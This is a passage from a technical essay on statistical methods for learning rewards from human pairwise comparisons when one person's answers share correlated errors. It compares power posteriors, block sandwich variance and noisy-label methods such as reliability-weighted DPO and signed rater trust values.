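which makes them count as their effective number. With c = 0.5, ρ is 0.25, so ω is 0.31 for ten answers and 0.04 for a hundred. The table compares the resulting odds with the correct ones in three illustrative cases. In the last case the person pictures new scenes for every question, but the learner uses a power of 0.31 anyway.

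| Answers | Assuming independence | With a power below one | Correct odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten "mountains", c = 0.5 | 397,000 to 1 for MOUNTAINS | 53 to 1 for MOUNTAINS | 168 to 1 for MOUNTAINS |
| 61 "mountains" and 39 "sea", c = 0.5 | 2 trillion to 1 for MOUNTAINS | 3 to 1 for MOUNTAINS | 15,600 to 1 for SEA |
| Eight "sea" and two "mountains", c = 0 | 2,290 to 1 for SEA | 11 to 1 for SEA | 2,290 to 1 for SEA |

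With an even prior, a power can never change which hypothesis the learner favours. In the second case, the learner still favours the wrong hypothesis, but at odds of 3 to 1 instead of 2 trillion to 1, so a little new evidence would be enough to correct it. In the third case, the power discards good evidence and could make the learner ask many unnecessary questions.

When the right power is unknown, Syring and Martin choose it by simulation. Their algorithm creates many new datasets by resampling the original one, calculates a 95% region from each, and counts how many of these regions contain the original estimate. It lowers the power to widen the regions if too few do, raises it if too many do, and stops when the proportion is close to 95%. The method assumes that the resampled items are independent, so a reward learner would have to resample whole blocks of answers or whole people. Resampling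 single answers would break up the runs of matching errors that the power is supposed to allow for.

Syring and Martin also require the posterior to converge to the true value as the data grow, which may never happen if all the answers come from one block.

Another limitation is that one power applies to the whole reward. Suppose a person's scenes affect how much they value the sea but not how much they value a low price. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the true standard deviation of the sea estimate was about 1.03, while the learner's posterior gave 0.24. Correcting this takes a power of about 0.06. If the price estimate's standard deviation of 0.24 was already correct, the same power would widen it to 1.03. Syring and Martin warn that scaling cannot correct a posterior with the wrong shape and will usually leave it too wide in some direction.

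Weights can instead vary between groups of answers. *Optimal combination of composite likelihoods using approximate Bayesian computation* (Li, White and Prangle, 2024) cites earlier findings that equal weights can give poor estimates when groups differ in size, and that the weights should also depend on how strongly the members of a group are correlated. At ρ = 0.25, each answer in a block of 100 would get a weight of 0.04, while an answer alone in its block would keep a weight of one. A person who answered a hundred similar questions in one sitting would then have about as much influence as someone who answered four questions on four different days.

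Instead of choosing a power, a researcher can keep the ordinary estimate and use the sandwich variance to correct its uncertainty. The result depends on what the researcher treats as one unit. If g is one answer's pull on the estimate, there are two ways to estimate J, the middle term of the sandwich:

by answer: J = Σ g²

by block: J = Σ (sum of g within the block)²

Only the second includes the correlation between answers. In the earlier example with 100 blocks of ten answers, the first averages about 169 instead of 550, so it makes no correction.

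*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) learns a reward from comparisons and estimates how often the comparisons were reversed. It uses a sandwich variance to set the width of its posterior but treats the comparisons as independent, and it states that its interval does not account for the correlation between comparisons that share a structure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, holds that a sound measure of uncertainty about rewards has to allow for both dependence and errors in the model.

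Grouping by block also needs many blocks, and Li and colleagues point out that uncertainty in J can make the posterior too wide. Their alternative is approximate Bayesian computation. The researcher picks a candidate value, simulates a dataset from it, and keeps the candidate if a summary of the simulated data is close to the same summary of the real data. After many rounds, the kept candidates form an approximate posterior.

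For reward inference, the simulator could model someone who pictures scenes, reuses them and sometimes pictures new ones, so the learner wouldn't have to add up the probabilities of thousands of possible samples. The simulator would still need a realistic value of c, however, so using it makes averaging over hidden samples easier to compute but not safer.

### Methods that look for wrong labels

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in one widely used set of human comparisons are unreliable. Developers of language models already use methods that allow for wrong labels, but most of these methods are designed to detect individual mistakes and can give wrong results when several labels are wrong in the same way.

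The simplest approach assumes that a fixed share of all labels have been flipped at random. In the holiday example, if 20% of labels are flipped on top of the person's ordinary mistakes, each answer multiplies the odds by 2.03 instead of 3.63. Ten answers of "mountains" then give odds of about 1,200 to 1 for MOUNTAINS instead of 397,000 to 1, but every further repeat still roughly doubles the odds.

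*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* criticises existing methods for assuming uniform error rates, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Letting the error rate vary by question makes the model more realistic, but the errors can still be independent of one another given each question's rate.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and give each comparison a weight of its own. They build on direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. If p is the probability that the true preference matches the label, their model gives the label a probability of

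w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

A label with a weight of one is treated as correct, one with a weight of one half has no effect, and one with a weight of zero is reversed. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit and then alternates between adjusting the weights and retraining the model. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly one for every comparison that agrees with the current model, so only comparisons that contradict it lose weight.

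This works well when the flips are random. Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons, after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. They compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. Their model won 53–55% of the time at all three flip rates, while a model trained by ordinary DPO on the flipped labels won 46% of the time at the lowest rate and 35% at the highest. Their method detected only about 30% of the flipped labels.

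A consistent run of errors, however, keeps its full weight. If all ten answers are "mountains", the first fit favours the mountains and every answer agrees with it. Adding better evidence may not help. In the earlier example, where Anna repeats one wrong verdict and Ben thinks afresh each time, the first fit to their pooled answers still favours the mountains. Ben's eight correct answers contradict that fit, so they may lose weight.

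Luo and colleagues recognise that their method needs a first fit that points in roughly the right direction. They show that even a minority of flipped labels can prevent this if the flips depend on some feature of the options, and the method then stays close to the wrong fit. In their simulations, the average angle between the estimated and true rewards was 0.38 radians with random flips and 0.57 with flips that depended on a feature, compared with about 0.15 when the labels were corrected. An unlucky set of beach scenes would cause feature-dependent errors, since it affects the comparisons that involve the sea.

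They also prove a limit on what any such method can do with one label per comparison. Even someone who knew the true reward, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misclassify a label with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

where d is the difference in reward between the two options. At the holiday example's gap of 1.29, this is 21.6%. A flipped label on a close question looks just like an ordinary mistake, so a learner needs more than the label itself to tell them apart. Who gave it, and what else they said in the same session, could supply some of the missing information.

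Several methods use the rater's identity. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a quality parameter for each rater to a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model. Given a rater's quality, the model treats the answers as independent, so it can still count consistent answers as reliable when they are not.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow the parameter to be negative. Each rater k has a trust value α_k, and the probability of preferring option A is

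P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_k × (r(A) − r(B))))

A rater with a positive trust value tends to agree with the reward, one with a value near zero answers more or less at random, and one with a negative value tends to choose the worse option. The learner can still learn from a rater with a negative value by reversing their answers. Because all of a rater's answers share one trust value, this method comes closer to modeling persistent error than the other recent methods do.

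Suppose 100 people share the reward SEA and each answers every question from one stored sample. About 78 of them will always choose the sea and 22 will always choose the mountains. The method would tend to give the 22 negative trust values and reverse their answers, which is the right correction. But if those 22 people preferred the mountains, their answers would be the same, and the method would reverse their true preferences. The method is designed for raters who are all judging the same thing, such as whether a robot has completed a task.

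It also depends on a reliable majority. Reversing the reward and every trust value at once leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the answers alone can't show which version is right. In simulations where most raters were reliable, Hosseini and colleagues recovered the right version about 99% of the time. With only one person, there is no majority of raters. A learner could try giving each of that person's sessions its own trust value, so that a session that contradicted most of the others would count in reverse. That would be a serious mistake if the person had changed their mind.

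The table summarises how these methods would treat ten answers of "mountains" that one person gave from a single misleading sample.

| What the method estimates | Effect on the ten answers |
| --- | --- |
| One flip rate for all labels | Each counts for less, but they still count as ten separate answers |
| A weight for each comparison | All keep their full weight if the first fit agrees with them |
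| The quality of each rater | They may gain weight because they are consistent |
| A signed trust value for each rater | The learner reverses them if most other raters disagree |
| The stored sample behind each block | They count as about four independent answers at c = 0.5 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence between comparisons, with no annotator effects, among the Bradley-Terry assumptions that often fail in practice. It mentions extensions for rankings and multidimensional rewards, but neither accounts for dependence among one person's answers within a session.

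A likelihood that allows comparisons to share a sample requires information about which answers belong together. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and they usually lack records of what the rater saw beforehand or when they took breaks. Without a rater's identity, a developer can't group answers by person or session, so they can't fit a block model or calculate the uncertainty by block. Recording an anonymous rater number and a session number with each comparison would take little effort, but it is probably too late to add them to most existing datasets.
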